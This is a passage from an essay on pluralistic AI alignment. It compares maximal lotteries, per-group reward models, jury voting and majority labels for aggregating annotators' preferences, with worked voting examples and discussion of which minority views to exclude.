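The method needs no identities or groups, and it copes well with some problems that trouble other rules. Near-identical answers can't split the vote, for example, and a cycle doesn't force an arbitrary choice. Suppose 40 annotators rank A, B, C, another 30 rank B, C, A, and 30 rank C, A, B. The majorities go in a circle, and the maximal lottery gives A 40%, B 20% and C 40%. (These aren't the shares of first choices, which are 40%, 30% and 30%.)

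Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour. They drew 2,048 comparisons from an invented population that matches the two-bloc example, in which 60% ranked the colours blue, red, green and 40% ranked them red, green, blue. Ordinary RLHF produced a model that almost always named red, the Borda winner. A training method that approximates a maximal lottery produced one that almost always named blue. When green was removed, the RLHF model switched to blue and the lottery model still named blue. When the population's preferences formed a three-way cycle, the lottery model named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one.

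Maura-Rivero and colleagues count the switch to blue as a success because they want the majority's favourite to win. But for the two people whose favourite is red, the lottery is worse than ordinary training. In the 51–49 version, A is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. If two members of the larger bloc changed sides, B would get all of it instead. A maximal lottery spreads its probability when majority preferences form a cycle, but not merely because individuals disagree, so it handles cycles far better than it protects minorities.

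If the aim is to give each bloc its share, a simpler lottery would draw one annotator at random and use that person's first choice. It would choose A 51% of the time and B 49%.

### Getting a kept view into an answer

A developer who has preserved several views still has to decide how a single language model should behave. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, which learns a reward model for each group. Averaging the reward models into one score brings back the original problem, and preference collapse can then remove most of what is left of the minority views.

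*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains a separate language model on each reward model and suggests three ways to use the set. The system can show the user several answers or merge them into one statement. It can also choose the language model that fits the user's stated preferences, or pick one at random according to the weights. In the two-bloc example, users would see both A and B, get the one they prefer, or get A 51% of the time and B 49%.

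Showing several answers gives users more to read, and a merged statement may please nobody. Matching answers to users requires asking them about themselves, and the paper warns that too much personalisation can create echo chambers. With random choice, the same person can ask twice and get conflicting advice, which matters far more for a dose of medicine than for a poem. The developer also has to train and run several language models. For highly contested subjects, the paper suggests that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these options.

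In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) instead applies the vote at the end, to the language model's answers. Each annotator gets a personal reward model, which is a weighted mix of a few shared scoring functions. Estimating a new person's weights can take little data; Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough. When a user sends a prompt, the language model writes several answers, a "jury" of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

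This makes the decision easy to inspect, and a developer can change the rule without retraining anything. But if all 100 annotators from the two-bloc example are on the jury, A wins under instant runoff (Freedman's preferred rule), and the 49 lose as they would have with majority labels. In the three-bloc example, the jury could pick any of the three answers, depending on the rule.

Someone therefore has to choose the rule. To inform that choice, Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, build a small portfolio of policies such that, for any of a wide range of rules, at least one policy is close to the best. Decision-makers can then compare how the policies behave rather than debate the formulas.

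### Which minority views to leave out

Some minority preferences probably shouldn't influence a model at all. If 10% of annotators prefer answers that abuse an ethnic group, few people would want a chatbot to be abusive 10% of the time.

One approach is to remove views that are far from everyone else's. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* scores each reward model by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator. A developer can remove models whose score is, for instance, more than five times the lowest achievable score. The paper proves that, in a perfectly calibrated ensemble, such models have at most a quarter of the total weight, and removing them changes the predicted share on any pair by at most 25 percentage points.

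But this filter measures how unusual a view is, not how harmful it is. Suppose 95 annotators agree about everything and five always prefer the opposite. A reward model for the five contradicts a random annotator 95% of the time, compared with 5% for the mainstream model, so the filter removes it. It does this whether the five approve of an insult or are the only ones who recognise it. If 30 of the 100 annotators approved of abuse, their reward model would contradict a random annotator 70% of the time, compared with 30% for the mainstream model, and the filter would keep it.

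A developer can instead exclude views because of their content, for example with a rule that no answer may demean people for their religion, however annotators vote. Such a rule is justified because a preference for abuse affects its targets, who may not be among the annotators, whereas a preference for brief answers mainly affects the person who asked. The rule should apply to majorities too, because majority voting doesn't protect those targets if 60% of a panel finds an insult funny.

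Whoever writes the rule can be wrong. Freedman imagines that researchers in 1956 had built a widely used AI and aligned it with the values of their time. Its values would now look repressive, and its continued use would hold back moral change. A rule against "offensive" opinions in 1956 could easily have excluded views that most people now hold.

This is a good reason to keep exclusions narrow, publish them, and apply them to the model's answers while leaving the annotators' votes in the records for a later team to reconsider. It isn't a reason to keep every view, because that is also a moral decision.

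### When a majority label is good enough

A majority label is easiest to justify when someone can check the answer. If the question is whether a program runs or a sum is correct, dissenting votes are mostly mistakes. Belay and colleagues criticise majority voting for subjective tasks but call it adequate for objective ones such as marking parts of speech, where they think even one annotator may be enough. Checking the answer directly is better still, but it may be too expensive to do for every item.

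A majority vote is also much easier to explain than the weights of an eight-model ensemble or a group that an algorithm found. Anyone can understand "three of the five annotators chose this answer", and an annotator who disagrees can see exactly why they lost. If a company has to give moderators or customers one consistent rule, a visible vote may be fairer than a more sensitive method that nobody can examine.

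Cost is a weaker argument for majority labels than it seems, because soft labels use the same votes and cost no more. Asking one person per comparison instead of five would cover five times as many comparisons for the same money and preserve more minority labels. The single labels would contain more errors, so this works better for questions of taste than for questions of fact. Majority labels are still cheaper than clustering annotators or training several reward models, and they don't require a project to store linked records that might reveal an annotator's politics or religion.
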